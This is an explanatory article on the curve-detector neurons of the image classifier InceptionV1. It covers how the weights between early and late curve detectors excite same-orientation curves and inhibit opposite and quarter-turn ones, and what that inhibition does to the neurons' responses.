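# Opposite-orientation inhibition in the curve detectors of InceptionV1

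## The curve detectors of InceptionV1

InceptionV1, a neural network that classifies photographs, contains a small family of neurons that each respond to curves in a particular orientation. Curve neurons in earlier layers excite the members of this family that share their orientation and inhibit those with the opposite orientation.

A research group at OpenAI worked this out by reading the network's weights, the numbers that training assigns to the connections between neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) used it as its first example of a circuit, a handful of neurons together with the weights that join them. The group chose curves partly as a test case. In 2020 most researchers accepted that image networks contain neurons for edges, but many doubted that they contain neurons for ears or faces. Curves lie between the two. They are simple enough to draw by the thousand, but a neuron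 that reliably detects them in photographs requires an explanation.

### The network

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, won the 2014 ImageNet image recognition contest, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models*. Given a picture, the network picks one of 1,000 fixed labels, such as "snorkel" or "frying pan". Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes about ten layers, each with hundreds of neurons, that process the image data in order. Distill, the online journal that published the curve research, puts the total at around 10,000 neurons, which is a lot to study by hand but feasible for a group.

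Each neuron in a convolutional layer of InceptionV1 is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. A curve neuron therefore produces a map of values, which are high wherever the image contains the kind of curve the neuron detects. Engineers call this map a channel, and writers on InceptionV1 use "neuron" and "channel" almost interchangeably. A value's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. Receptive fields grow from layer to layer because each layer takes its input from the maps of the previous layer.

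At any one position the arithmetic is short. The network multiplies each nearby value *a* in the previous layer by a weight *w*, sums the products and adds a constant *b*, the bias:

*z* = *b* + Σ *w* · *a*

The sum *z* is the neuron's pre-activation. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) function then converts it to the output, max(0, *z*). This leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative sums to zero. Suppose two earlier neurons have the values 3 and 2, their weights are +2 and −4, and the bias is 1. The pre-activation is 6 − 8 + 1 = −1, so the output is 0. If the second neuron's value had been 0, the output would have been 7.

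Values in the earlier layer have also passed through a ReLU and can't be negative, so an active earlier neuron excites a neuron in the next layer if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. An output of zero doesn't show how far below zero the sum fell, so seeing inhibition requires looking at the pre-activation.

The first five layers are conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b. The last two are usually called 3a and 3b, and the next layer is 4a. Curve neurons appear in every layer from conv2d2 to 4a. In conv2d2 they are tiny, and some respond to several nested arcs at once while others respond to a line with short strokes sticking out of it. The first general-purpose curve detectors are in 3a. These "early" curve detectors also respond weakly to curves turned 180 degrees from the ones they respond to best. The "late" curve detectors, in 3b, no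 longer do. By 4a the neurons correspond more to objects than to shapes. The photographs that activate one of them show the tops of cups and pans from an angle, though at first it looks like a detector of upward curves with some confusing extra behaviour.

### Ten neurons in layer 3b

The research centres on a family of ten curve detectors, all in layer 3b. Each responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, called its preferred orientation, and its response falls off gradually as a curve turns away from it. Olah and Cammarata's group give the typical radius of these curves as around 60 pixels, though the neurons also respond to a wide range of smaller and larger radii. They fire at only about one image position in ten.

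Colour, brightness and texture have little effect on how a curve neuron responds. It responds to both the rim of a clock and a thin drawn arc. However, Olah and colleagues report that curve neurons respond slightly more strongly to curves with different colours on their two sides, and to curves with short lines running perpendicular to them, like the marks around a dial. There is no settled explanation for the effect of the perpendicular lines.

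The definition excludes many neurons related to curves, such as units that respond to circles, spirals or S-shapes, because a curve is only part of what they detect. It also excludes units that respond to straight lines or sharp corners.

The ten curve detectors cover nearly all orientations. *Zoom In* slightly overstates this when it says that together they "tile the full 360 degrees". A plot of all ten responses around a circle has two large gaps near the top and smaller ones near the bottom. Part of the explanation is that 3b also contains double curve detectors, neurons that respond to curves in two quite different orientations, and these partly fill the gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, made the same kind of plot and also found several orientations for which no single neuron in the family responds.

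### What "opposite" means for a curve

A horizontal line is still horizontal when the page is turned upside down. Because a line's orientation repeats every 180 degrees, two lines can differ in orientation by at most 90 degrees.

An arch turned upside down becomes a bowl, and only another half turn restores the arch. A curve's orientation therefore runs over the full 360 degrees, and every curve has an opposite, the same curve turned by 180 degrees so that it bends the other way. A line has no such opposite, because half a turn gives back the same line. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sort the network's neurons by how far their features must turn before they repeat. The families for lines and edges repeat after 180 degrees, a few units for hatched textures repeat after 90, and the curve family repeats only after 360.

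The edge is horizontal at both the top of an arch and the bottom of a bowl, so a neuron that detected only the direction of the edge at that point would respond equally to both. The two curves differ in which way the edge bends on either side. A curve rotated 90 degrees from the arch, shaped like a bracket, has a vertical edge at its middle. So although the opposite curve is 180 degrees away from the preferred one, it has the same edge direction at its middle, while the bracket does not.

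Many objects contain curves of opposite orientations. The upper half of a dinner plate's rim is an arch and the lower half is a bowl, and a complete circle contains curves of every orientation.

### Measuring the preference

The OpenAI group tested the family of curve detectors in two ways, both familiar from research on animal vision, in which researchers show an animal many versions of a stimulus and record how strongly a cell responds. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah acknowledges that this approach draws on neuroscience and uses the curve neurons' response to orientation as the example.

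In the first test, the researchers took photographs that made one curve neuron fire, rotated them gradually, and recorded the responses of the whole family. Plotted against the angle, each neuron's response is a roughly bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation. As one neuron stops firing, its neighbour starts. This is good evidence that the ten neurons detect the same thing at different angles. If they detected unrelated patterns, there would be no reason for them to fire in order as the image turned.

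The December 2020 article puts the idea into a formula. Let *x* be an image patch, *f*(*x*) the list of the ten neurons' responses to it, and *g* a turn by one tenth of a circle, or 36 degrees. Then

*f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*)

On the left side of the equation, *g* rotates the picture, and on the right it moves every response one place along the list. If the equation holds, rotating the picture has the same effect on the responses as shifting them along the list, and the function is called equivariant. Olah and colleagues say that the curve family satisfies the equation "at least approximately", a necessary qualification because the real neurons aren't spaced at even intervals of 36 degrees.

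Photographs come without labels for radius or angle, and a researcher can't change one property while holding the rest constant. For the second test, the group therefore drew its own curves, varying radius and orientation step by step, and recorded how each neuron responded to every combination. The best drawings drove neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average response to the images in the dataset.

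Most positions in most photographs have no clear curve, so a curve neuron usually outputs zero and its average output is low. A clean arc at exactly the right angle was therefore bound to produce an output far above that average. The result is strong evidence that a curve alone, with no clock or wheel around it, is enough to activate the neuron, but much weaker evidence about how the neuron sorts ordinary photographs, in which clean arcs are rare.

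The drawn curves also showed how radius and orientation interact. When responses are plotted by orientation and radius, the region of strong response forms a triangle. Nearly straight curves activate a neuron only within a narrow range of orientations, while tight curves activate it over a broad one. This is expected geometrically, since a tight arc covers many directions along its length and some part of it is likely to match the neuron's preferred orientation.

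The edges of the triangle are ragged. In places, a change in the drawing too small for a person to notice changed the response by several standard deviations. The neurons do detect curves, but they are fragile. The researchers found similar fragility in other families of neurons, as early as the edge detectors of conv2d1, the second layer.

A straight edge can be thought of as a curve of infinite radius, and the neurons respond weakly to one at the right angle. They might therefore detect anything that runs in roughly the right direction, curved or not. To test this, the researchers drew angles made of two straight arms meeting at a corner. A neuron responded when either arm lined up with the direction of its preferred curve, and responded most when the whole angle came closest to that curve. The researchers then rounded the corner in stages until the angle became a smooth arc, and the peak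 response rose at each stage. Rounding should have made little difference if only direction mattered, so curvature clearly adds to the response.

Filled shapes and changes of colour, which the group also tried, left the basic preference in place.

### The Circuits thread

Chris Olah noticed in mid-2018 that the curve neurons formed a family, and made the first versions of these plots. Around then he also began studying how neurons arise from their input weights. Gabriel Goh extended that work and discovered that negative weights can be used to make a neuron more specialised. This was the first of what the group came to call motifs, patterns that recur in many circuits. Nick Cammarata then studied the curve detectors in detail. The group had expected to spend about a week on the family, but the work took months.

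The results appeared in Distill as part of the Circuits thread, a series of short articles with room for outside commentary. The journal asked readers to treat the thread as "early stage exploratory research". The curve detectors were among the neurons the group understood best. In the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of the network's 10,000 neurons quite well, with coverage of about 80 percent in the early layers.

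*Zoom In* opened the thread on 10 March 2020 and included the claim about excitation and inhibition. A survey of the first five layers followed, then an article on how the curve neurons behave, which Distill announced as the first of three about the family. The article on equivariance, published on 8 December 2020, described the inhibition more precisely, using four curve detectors spaced 90 degrees apart. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, published on 27 January 2021, covers a different family but mentions that biologists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals.

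The second curve article, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), appeared three days later. It moved from what the neurons respond to to how the network builds them, and tested its account with a network whose weights were set by hand. A third article was meant to compare curve neurons across different models, but it does not appear in the thread's list. Distill (2021) announced a hiatus on 2 July 2021, although existing threads could still add to their work.

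## The pattern in the weights

To tell whether one curve neuron excites or inhibits another, a researcher has to pick 25 numbers out of an array of hundreds of thousands. A late curve detector, in layer 3b, takes input from all 256 channels of 3a and from several positions in each. Its pre-activation at image position *p* is, to a good first approximation,

*z*(*p*) = *b* + Σ *W*(*c*, *d*) · *a*(*c*, *p* + *d*)

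The sum runs over every input channel *c* and every offset *d* from the position *p*. The offsets form a 5 by 5 square because InceptionV1 splits each of these layers into parallel branches with different grid sizes, and the curve detectors all sit in the 5x5 branch. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, counted 30 curve-related neurons in 3b and found all of them in that branch, which holds only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. They put the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in 10²⁰.

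The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four dimensions: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) explains how to make such an array readable by fixing the input and output channels, which leaves a 5 by 5 grid of signed numbers. Each number gives the effect that an early neuron firing at one offset has on a late neuron. Neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart in the original image, because 3a reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a map 28 positions wide.

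Interpreting the grid requires knowing what the two channels detect. To find out, the OpenAI group used feature visualization, which adjusts an image until it makes a chosen neuron fire as strongly as possible. For a curve detector, the result is a picture of curves, which then represents the neuron in diagrams. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues compare these pictures to the variable names an engineer assigns when working out what a compiled program does. Such names can be wrong or incomplete. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) warn in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* that the picture doesn't capture everything a neuron responds to, so interpreting the weights also relies on the tests with rotated photographs and drawn curves.

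Each late neuron has 256 of these grids, too many to print, so the early vision survey shows the inputs with the largest L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Squaring removes the sign, so a strong inhibitor ranks as high as an equally strong exciter. Readers worried about cherry-picking could also click on any neuron to see its 50 strongest inputs. The group set the grids side by side, an arrangement known as small multiples, to compare several connections at once. According to the credits of *Curve Circuits*, Olah made the first versions of many of these weight diagrams and Cammarata extended them.

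### The bottleneck and expanded weights

The formula above omits a step. A 5x5 convolution over 256 channels takes a lot of computation, so InceptionV1 first reduces the number of channels. According to *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), a 1x1 convolution in 3b's 5x5 branch reduces the 256 channels to 32, and the 5x5 convolution then produces 96 outputs from those 32. Together the two steps need about 85,000 weights, compared with about 614,000 for a direct 5x5 convolution.

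No single stored weight therefore connects an early curve detector to a late one. Write *U*(*k*, *c*) for the weight from channel *c* of 3a to bottleneck neuron *k*, and *V*(*k*, *d*) for the weight from that bottleneck neuron, at offset *d*, to the late detector. Multiplying along each route and adding up the 32 routes gives the expanded weight:

*W*(*c*, *d*) = Σ *V*(*k*, *d*) · *U*(*k*, *c*)

The published grids show this number. The group preferred it because the bottleneck neurons are hard to interpret. So much information passes through so few of them that they often respond to several unrelated things, and it is easier to skip them and look at the wider layer behind.

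The multiplication ignores the bottleneck's own ReLU, which Olah and colleagues mention in a note to *Zoom In*. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is less careful and describes the pre-activation of a 3b curve detector as a linear function of 3a, when it is a linear function of the bottleneck.

The expanded weight leaves out the ReLU, so it can be 0 even when an early neuron affects a late one. Suppose an early neuron has the value 1 and feeds two bottleneck neurons through weights of +1 and −1, and both of those feed the late neuron through weights of +1. The expanded weight is (+1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) = 0. But the first bottleneck neuron outputs 1 and the ReLU sets the second to 0, so the late neuron receives 1.

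An expanded weight can even have the wrong sign. If the −1 were −2, the expanded weight would be −1, which looks like inhibition, but the late neuron would still receive +1. If each bottleneck neuron also had a bias of 3, the two would output 3 and 3 with the early neuron off, and 4 and 1 with it on. The total would fall from 6 to 5, matching the expanded weight of −1. Expanded weights are exact as long as the bottleneck neurons involved stay above zero, and become unreliable when some of those neurons switch on and off.

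*Visualizing Weights* describes a real example of this kind of failure. Some neurons in 3b detect the boundaries of objects, partly by responding to a change from fine texture to coarse. Their input about this change comes from the high-low frequency detectors in 3a, each of which is excited by fine texture on one side of its receptive field and coarse texture on the other. Fine texture on the wrong side inhibits it. A boundary detector such as neuron 345 of 3b responds to the change in either direction, so it takes input from detectors facing both ways. At any given place, fine texture excites one set of these detectors and inhibits the other. When the weights are multiplied through to neuron 89 of conv2d2, two layers back, these effects cancel. The expanded weights therefore make neuron 89 look nearly irrelevant, although it can strongly excite or inhibit the boundary detector, depending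 on the rest of the image.

Voss and colleagues suggest some remedies. One is to compute the largest effect an early neuron can have on a later one. Another is to measure its effect on a particular image, or to collect such measurements over many images and look for the main cases.

Skipping ReLUs is somewhat less of a concern for the curve detectors than for the boundary detectors, because the grids between early and late curve detectors skip only the bottleneck's ReLU, while the boundary example also skips the one at 3a. Cancellation also tends to hide connections, whereas the curve grids show large weights in an orderly shape. That order is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 256 grids of a late neuron are mixtures of the same 32 bottleneck grids, so an error at one cell could easily repeat at its neighbours. The weights are good evidence for the pattern, but only the network's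 response to actual curves can confirm that the bottleneck's ReLU doesn't disrupt it.

### Tangent curves

Late curve detectors get most of their input from early curve detectors and line detectors. Olah and colleagues concentrate on the early curve detectors, starting with an early and a late detector that share an orientation. In the grid of weights between them, the strong positive weights lie along a curve with the same shape as the one the late detector responds to, and the surrounding weights are slightly negative or close to zero.

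Take a late detector that prefers arches. Its grids for an early arch detector and an early bowl detector look roughly like this, with only the signs of the large weights marked (a sketch, not measured values):

```
 early arch (same)       early bowl (opposite)

  0  0  0  0  0            0  0  0  0  0
  0  +  +  +  0            0  −  −  −  0
  +  0  0  0  +            −  0  0  0  −
  0  0  0  0  0            0  0  0  0  0
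  0  0  0  0  0            0  0  0  0  0
```

A small arch at any point along the large arch adds to the late neuron's input. Olah and colleagues call these small pieces "tangent curves" because each touches the larger curve and runs in its direction. A long arch in the image activates early arch detectors at many of the marked positions, and their contributions add up, while an arch that is short or in the wrong place activates fewer.

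The weights from the early detector of the opposite orientation are negative at every point along the late neuron's preferred curve. A small bowl therefore inhibits the late neuron most where a piece of the preferred arch would lie.

Some pairs neither match nor oppose each other exactly. When the early detector is turned slightly away from the late one, the weights along the curve are often still positive but stronger on one side. The right flank of an arch slopes downwards to the right, and so does the middle of a small arch turned slightly clockwise. An early detector turned clockwise therefore fits the right flank better than the left, and its weights are larger there. Turning it anticlockwise moves the larger weights to the left flank. Merely pairing neurons with similar preferences would not explain this shift towards the better-aligned end.

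### Four detectors and sixteen grids

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah et al., December 2020) shows the pattern more fully. For four orientations 90 degrees apart, it shows all sixteen grids from each early curve detector to each late one. The signs are as follows, with angles measured from an arbitrary starting orientation.

| Early detector | Late, 0° | Late, 90° | Late, 180° | Late, 270° |
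|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | excites | inhibits | inhibits (opposite) | inhibits |
| 90° | inhibits | excites | inhibits | inhibits (opposite) |
| 180° | inhibits (opposite) | inhibits | excites | inhibits |
| 270° | inhibits | inhibits (opposite) | inhibits | excites |

The grids on the diagonal are excitatory, and the rest are inhibitory. The article correctly describes excitation by the same orientation and inhibition by the opposite one, but this covers only eight of the sixteen grids. The other eight, which connect detectors a quarter turn apart, are also inhibitory. "Opposite-orientation inhibition" is thus a convenient name for part of a broader pattern, in which early curves well away from the preferred orientation inhibit the late detector. Since slightly turned curves still excite it, the effect must change sign somewhere between a small tilt and a quarter turn.

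According to a note in the article, the authors picked these four detectors for teaching purposes, because their weights are tidy and their orientations are evenly spaced. That is reasonable for a diagram, but it means the sixteen grids illustrate the pattern without showing how common it is. The other detectors in the family presumably have messier weights, since otherwise the authors wouldn't have needed to choose.

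Quarter turns also help because a square grid of cells maps exactly onto itself when rotated by 90 degrees, regardless of the network. Ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36 degrees apart, and a 36-degree rotation puts most cells between other cells. Even a perfectly regular family would therefore look irregular at that spacing.

There is some evidence that the four examples are not the only ones that fit the rule. *Zoom In* claims excitation for every pair of early and late curve detectors in similar orientations, and *Visualizing Weights* shows a grid of small multiples for a variety of curve detectors. Neither quantifies how closely each pair follows the rule. A simple count, such as the share of pairs with the predicted sign at each angular difference, would be more persuasive than a well-chosen figure.

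Neurons that respond to colour follow a related but different rule. In the equivariance article's example, a later colour neuron is excited by earlier neurons of the same hue and inhibited by those of slightly different hue, while the weights from neurons of very different hue are close to zero. In earlier layers, neurons of very different hue are the ones that inhibit. Inhibition can therefore occur at different places on a circle of features, so the curve pattern does not follow just from orientations forming a circle.

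### One grid for many pairs

In the sixteen-grid figure, moving down the diagonal turns the grid. The positive weights for the arch pair form an arch, and those for the bowl pair form a bowl. The inhibitory grids turn in the same way. Olah and colleagues call a circuit with this property equivariant, and they express it as

*W*(*a* → *b*) = *W*(*T*(*a*) → *T*(*b*))

Here *a* is an early neuron at some position, *b* is a late neuron, and *T* is a transformation such as a quarter turn. Applying *T* to both neurons, including their relative position, leaves the weight between them unchanged. Ordinary convolution satisfies the same equation when *T* is a shift across the image, because the network is designed to use the same weights at every position. The network learned the rotational version in training rather than having it built in, and it holds only approximately.

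A family with *n* early and *n* late detectors at even spacing has *n*² grids between them. Under the equation, pairs separated by the same angle have the same grid, up to rotation, so *n* grids describe them all. The sixteen grids above reduce to four: one for the same orientation, one for the opposite, and one for a quarter turn in each direction.

Some other circuits in the network are simpler because only their inputs or only their outputs have an orientation. For example, curve detectors of all orientations feed a circle detector, and a circle looks the same at any angle. Conversely, high-low frequency detectors have orientations but combine inputs that don't. In the curve-to-curve circuit, both the inputs and the outputs have orientations, so a weight makes sense only in terms of the angle between the two detectors it connects.

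The real family departs from this ideal. Olah and colleagues warn that one unit may be wired slightly differently from the others, which a researcher who trusted the symmetry would miss. The family of ten curve detectors also has gaps, where orientations are missing. Gorton filled several of these gaps using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a layer's activity into simpler components. This suggests that the network represents the missing orientations with combinations of neurons, but Gorton measured only how the components respond to curves, not whether the weights behind them follow the same pattern.

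The OpenAI group also reasoned that if curve detectors naturally form rotated copies, a network designed to have rotated copies should learn curve detectors. To test this, the group trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half of the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotations. Its accuracy was "abysmal" because nobody had tuned it, but its version of 3b contained curve detectors and counterparts of several other families. The group counts this as a successful prediction. The result supports the idea that the curve family is a natural set of rotated copies, but it doesn't test whether curve detectors with opposite orientations inhibit each other.

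### A theorem about symmetric networks

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that explains part of why training would produce this symmetry. If a network as a whole respects some symmetry, for instance by giving a picture the same label however it is turned, and its weights are "identifiable", then every layer must respect the symmetry too. Identifiable roughly means that any other weights computing the same function differ only in the order or scale of the neurons within a layer.

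The idea of the proof is easiest to see for a convolutional network and a quarter turn. Take a classifier that ignores quarter turns, and turn every filter in it. The new network treats an image just as the old one treated the image turned the other way, so it gives the same labels. The two networks compute the same function, and by identifiability they can differ only in the order and scale of their neurons. The turned filters must therefore be the old filters in a new order. Each filter either has turned copies elsewhere in its layer or looks the same after the turn, and the weights between the copies match as in the equation above. (The theorem allows for inactive and duplicate neurons, which would otherwise break the argument, by requiring identifiability only after removing them.)

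InceptionV1 doesn't clearly meet either assumption. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for networks with certain other activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent, but for deep ReLU networks it remains an open problem. One obstacle is the identity max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*) = *x*. Because of it, a pair of ReLU neurons with opposite weights can pass a signal through unchanged, which allows different sets of weights to compute the same function. Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR10, a set of tiny labelled photographs, and encouraged them to respect left-right mirroring. With the hyperbolic tangent, the first-layer filters were either symmetric or had mirrored copies, some with the sign reversed. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that obeys the same identity, many filters instead had negated copies that let the signal bypass the nonlinearity.

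The other assumption, exact symmetry of the whole network, fails more plainly for rotation. Most photographs are upright, so training on them does little to make a classifier treat an upside-down dog like an upright one. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) reports that the performance of ImageNet models on rotated pictures generally dropped as the range of rotation grew. The assumption is more plausible for mirroring, since dogs in photographs can face either left or right. In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) found that networks trained on ImageNet with mirrored copies of the pictures came close to having this symmetry in every layer, despite the ReLU.

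Rotated families are common in InceptionV1's early layers, but in the middle layers they are replaced by mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right. If a symmetry of the whole classifier produced the rotated curve detectors, rotated families should persist through the middle layers. The curve detectors more likely reflect the statistics of small image patches, where edges and curves appear at every angle even though whole dogs do not. The theorem makes symmetric weights in trained networks less surprising, but it doesn't explain the symmetry in these curve detectors.

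The evidence for inhibition comes from the grids, because the theorem does not determine the signs of the weights. It leaves open which symmetry acts inside each layer, and a network in which detectors for opposite curves excited each other could satisfy it equally well.

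## What the inhibition does to a neuron's response

Inhibition from detectors of the opposite curve could sharpen a late curve detector's response by removing a false response to that curve or by narrowing the peak around the preferred one. Fairly good indirect evidence supports the first effect. Narrowing probably happens too, but mainly because of inhibition from detectors a quarter turn away.

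### Echoes

Early curve detectors respond weakly to curves in the opposite orientation, which the OpenAI group calls an echo. The group's plots of each layer's responses across all orientations show echoes in conv2d2 and 3a, but none in 3b.

Echoes aren't surprising in neurons built from edge and line detectors, since an arch and a bowl share an edge direction at the middle.

The echo disappears between 3a and 3b, where early detectors inhibit late ones of the opposite orientation. This suggests, but does not establish, that the inhibition removes the echo. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe the negative weights without mentioning echoes. The group's study of how the neurons behave describes the echoes but leaves the wiring to a later article.

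A late arch detector also differs from an early one by adding up small arches along a long arched path. A large bowl touches that path at only one point, so the echoes of the early arch detectors would add up poorly for a bowl. This would weaken the late neuron's echo even if the neuron had no negative weights, and inhibition may only remove what remains.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why a network might use inhibition here instead of a bias. Suppose a late arch detector takes input from one early arch detector and one early bowl detector. Each early detector outputs 1 for its preferred curve and 0.3 (the echo) for the opposite one.

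Let the weights be +1 from the early arch detector and −0.5 from the early bowl detector. For an arch, the late neuron's pre-activation is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. For a bowl, it is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the late neuron does not respond to the bowl.

A negative bias can do the same thing. With a bias of −0.3 and no inhibitory weight, the late neuron outputs 0.7 for the arch and 0 for the bowl. Bias and inhibition differ in effect when both early neurons respond twice as strongly, as they might to a picture with more contrast.

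| Stimulus | Output with inhibition | Output with bias only |
|---|---|---|
| Arch | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Bowl | 0 | 0 |
| Arch, doubled | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Bowl, doubled | 0 | 0.3 |

The bias subtracts the same amount for every picture, while the inhibition grows with the input. If *s* is the strength of the bowl, the pre-activation with inhibition is −0.2*s*, which is negative however large *s* gets. Any inhibitory weight larger than 0.3 in magnitude would keep it negative.

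A bias of −0.6 would also stop the neuron from responding to the doubled bowl, but the neuron would miss faint arches. An arch at half strength would give 0.5 − 0.6, which is negative, so the output would be 0, whereas the neuron with inhibition would still output 0.425. The real curve detectors respond in much the same way whatever the brightness, and inhibition makes that easier.

*Why Do Networks Have Inhibitory/negative Connections?* supports the general point with a proof that networks without negative weights can't approximate every function if their activation functions never decrease, as is true of the ReLU. In such a network, raising an input can never lower an output. If the bowl in the example were four times as strong, the early neurons would output 1.2 and 4, both higher than the 1 and 0.3 that an ordinary arch produces. If all later weights were positive, the late neuron would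 have to respond at least as strongly to this bowl as to the arch, whatever its bias.

This is a simple case of the specialisation motif that Gabriel Goh discovered. The early neuron responds to arches and weakly to bowls, but the late neuron responds only to arches.

### The width of the main peak

In the same example, inhibition from the opposite orientation removes the echo without narrowing the peak. Let *B*(*θ*) be the early arch detector's response to a curve turned by an angle *θ* from the arch. Suppose the early bowl detector's echo has the same shape at 0.3 times the height. Near the arch, the late neuron's input is then

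*B*(*θ*) − 0.5 · 0.3 · *B*(*θ*) = 0.85 · *B*(*θ*)

The inhibition lowers the peak slightly without changing its width. Real echoes won't match the main peak's shape this closely, and very broad peaks would overlap. Even so, the opposite detector can do little to narrow the peak, because it responds least to curves on the peak's flanks.

The detectors a quarter turn away are much better placed to narrow the response. A curve turned 45 degrees from the preferred orientation is equally far from the preferences of the same-orientation detector and one of the quarter-turn detectors, so the two respond to it equally if their response curves have the same shape. A negative weight from the quarter-turn detector therefore reduces the response more on the flanks than at the peak. With weights of equal size and opposite sign, the two inputs would cancel at 45 degrees.

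The grids for four detectors, described earlier, contain this quarter-turn inhibition in both directions. Together, the negative weights could therefore narrow the peak and remove the false response, with the opposite-orientation weights mostly doing the second. A negative bias would also narrow the peak by cutting off its lower part.

### Photographs and neuron 3b:379

The OpenAI group looked most closely at how one late curve detector, neuron 379 of layer 3b, responds to photographs. They found that its pre-activation averaged about −200 across the ImageNet dataset and that it fired in 11 percent of cases.

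Nick Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. He sampled a fixed number at random from each band of activation 100 units wide, so that the rare strong responses were well represented. He sorted the images into four groups:

- **Curve:** a curve close to the preferred orientation that crosses most of the image.
- **Imperfect curve:** a similar curve with a clear defect, such as being too flat or slightly off in orientation.
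- **Unrelated:** no curve.
- **Opposing curve:** a curve more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.

Activation separated the labels cleanly. Good curves produced the strongest responses, and imperfect curves produced weak positive ones. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. Opposing curves produced the most negative values.

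This order suggests that the wrong curve activates the neuron less than no curve does, which is consistent with inhibition. Only negative weights can push the pre-activation below the bias. A very negative bias, partly offset by excitation from straight lines, could produce the same order, but the order and the negative weights in the grids together make inhibition the more likely explanation.

The sign change at around 45 degrees also fits the quarter-turn account above, although line detectors and the bias affect the angle where it occurs too. The study can't isolate the effect of the opposite orientation because its "opposing" label covers three quarters of the circle.

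After labelling hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and couldn't always tell whether a faint curve was real. The group checked the images with attribution, which multiplies each 3a neuron's activation by its weight to 3b:379 to give its contribution. Pictures made from these contributions showed subtle curves in many images that he had not labelled as curves.

The group also weighted each activation level by its size and by how often it occurs. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the neuron's output. Some of the rest was probably labelling error, but the neuron does seem to misfire on noisy images, so the inhibition does not remove every false response.

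### Tense images

Because the ReLU discards negative values, the most negative images may reveal little about what inhibition is for, as Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images*, point out. Some algebra makes the objection exact. Let *E* be the sum of a neuron's positive inputs, *I* the total size of its negative inputs and *b* its bias. Its output is

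max(0, *b* + *E* − *I*)

Without inhibition, the output would be max(0, *b* + *E*). Inhibition changes the output only when *I* and *b* + *E* are both above zero, so it has no effect unless the image would otherwise have made the neuron fire.

In the worked example, deleting the inhibitory weight raises the late neuron's output for a bowl from 0 to 0.3 because the early arch detector has an echo. If that detector had no echo, and the early neurons' outputs for a bowl were 0 and 1, the late neuron's pre-activation would be −0.5 with the weight and 0 without it. Its output would be 0 either way, so the weight would be useless for bowls. How useful opposite-orientation inhibition is therefore depends on the early neurons being imperfect, and the echoes in 3a are good evidence that they are.

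Hamblin and colleagues call images that strongly excite and inhibit a neuron at the same time "maximally tense". Without its negative weights, the neuron would wrongly fire at these images. The OpenAI group's attribution pictures used absolute values, so exciting and inhibiting features appeared together. Hamblin and colleagues make separate pictures of the positive and negative contributions, showing which parts of an image excite the neuron and which inhibit it. A second technique maps the different ways in which many images both excite and inhibit the neuron. Their case study is again 3b:379.

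The echo should make an opposite curve mildly tense for a curve detector. A scalloped edge, with small bowls along a large arch, might be more tense, because line detectors could respond to the overall arch while each small bowl activated an early bowl detector where its weight to the curve detector is negative.

Hamblin and colleagues tested whether people could learn to predict a neuron's most inhibiting images from its most exciting ones. People could do this for the first layer but not for later ones. A first-layer neuron weights the pixels directly, so its most inhibiting image is roughly a photographic negative of its most exciting one. No such rule holds in later layers, so the image that most inhibits an arch detector need not be a bowl, even though a bowl looks like the opposite of an arch.

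The same group had already presented a broader theory at a vision science conference. In *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) propose that each feature has an "inhibitory feature surround" that lets the network build many different selective features. They tested this by "virtual lesioning" of inhibitory connections and report that the results support it. The abstract gives no figures and mentions curve detectors only as an example of an interpretable feature, so it adds little evidence for this particular circuit.

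### Inhibition as a by-product of compression

Hamblin and colleagues also warn that superposition can produce the same mixture of excitation and inhibition. A layer in superposition stores more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. In *Zoom In*, for example, Olah and colleagues describe a car detector in layer 4c whose signal the next layer spreads over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Dogs would also excite a later neuron that collects the car signal from these neurons, and a negative weight from another dog neuron could cancel that excitation. A photograph of a dog would then both excite and inhibit the car neuron, even though dogs and cars have little in common.

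Small networks trained to compute absolute values use inhibition in this way. Suppose a hidden neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and connects to the outputs for A and B with weights ½ and 2. When A is 1 and B is 0, the hidden neuron's value is 2. The output for A is then 1, as it should be, but the output for B is 4 instead of 0. A second hidden neuron strongly inhibits B's output, pushing it below zero so that the ReLU sets it to 0. This inhibition only corrects an error caused by the two features sharing a neuron.

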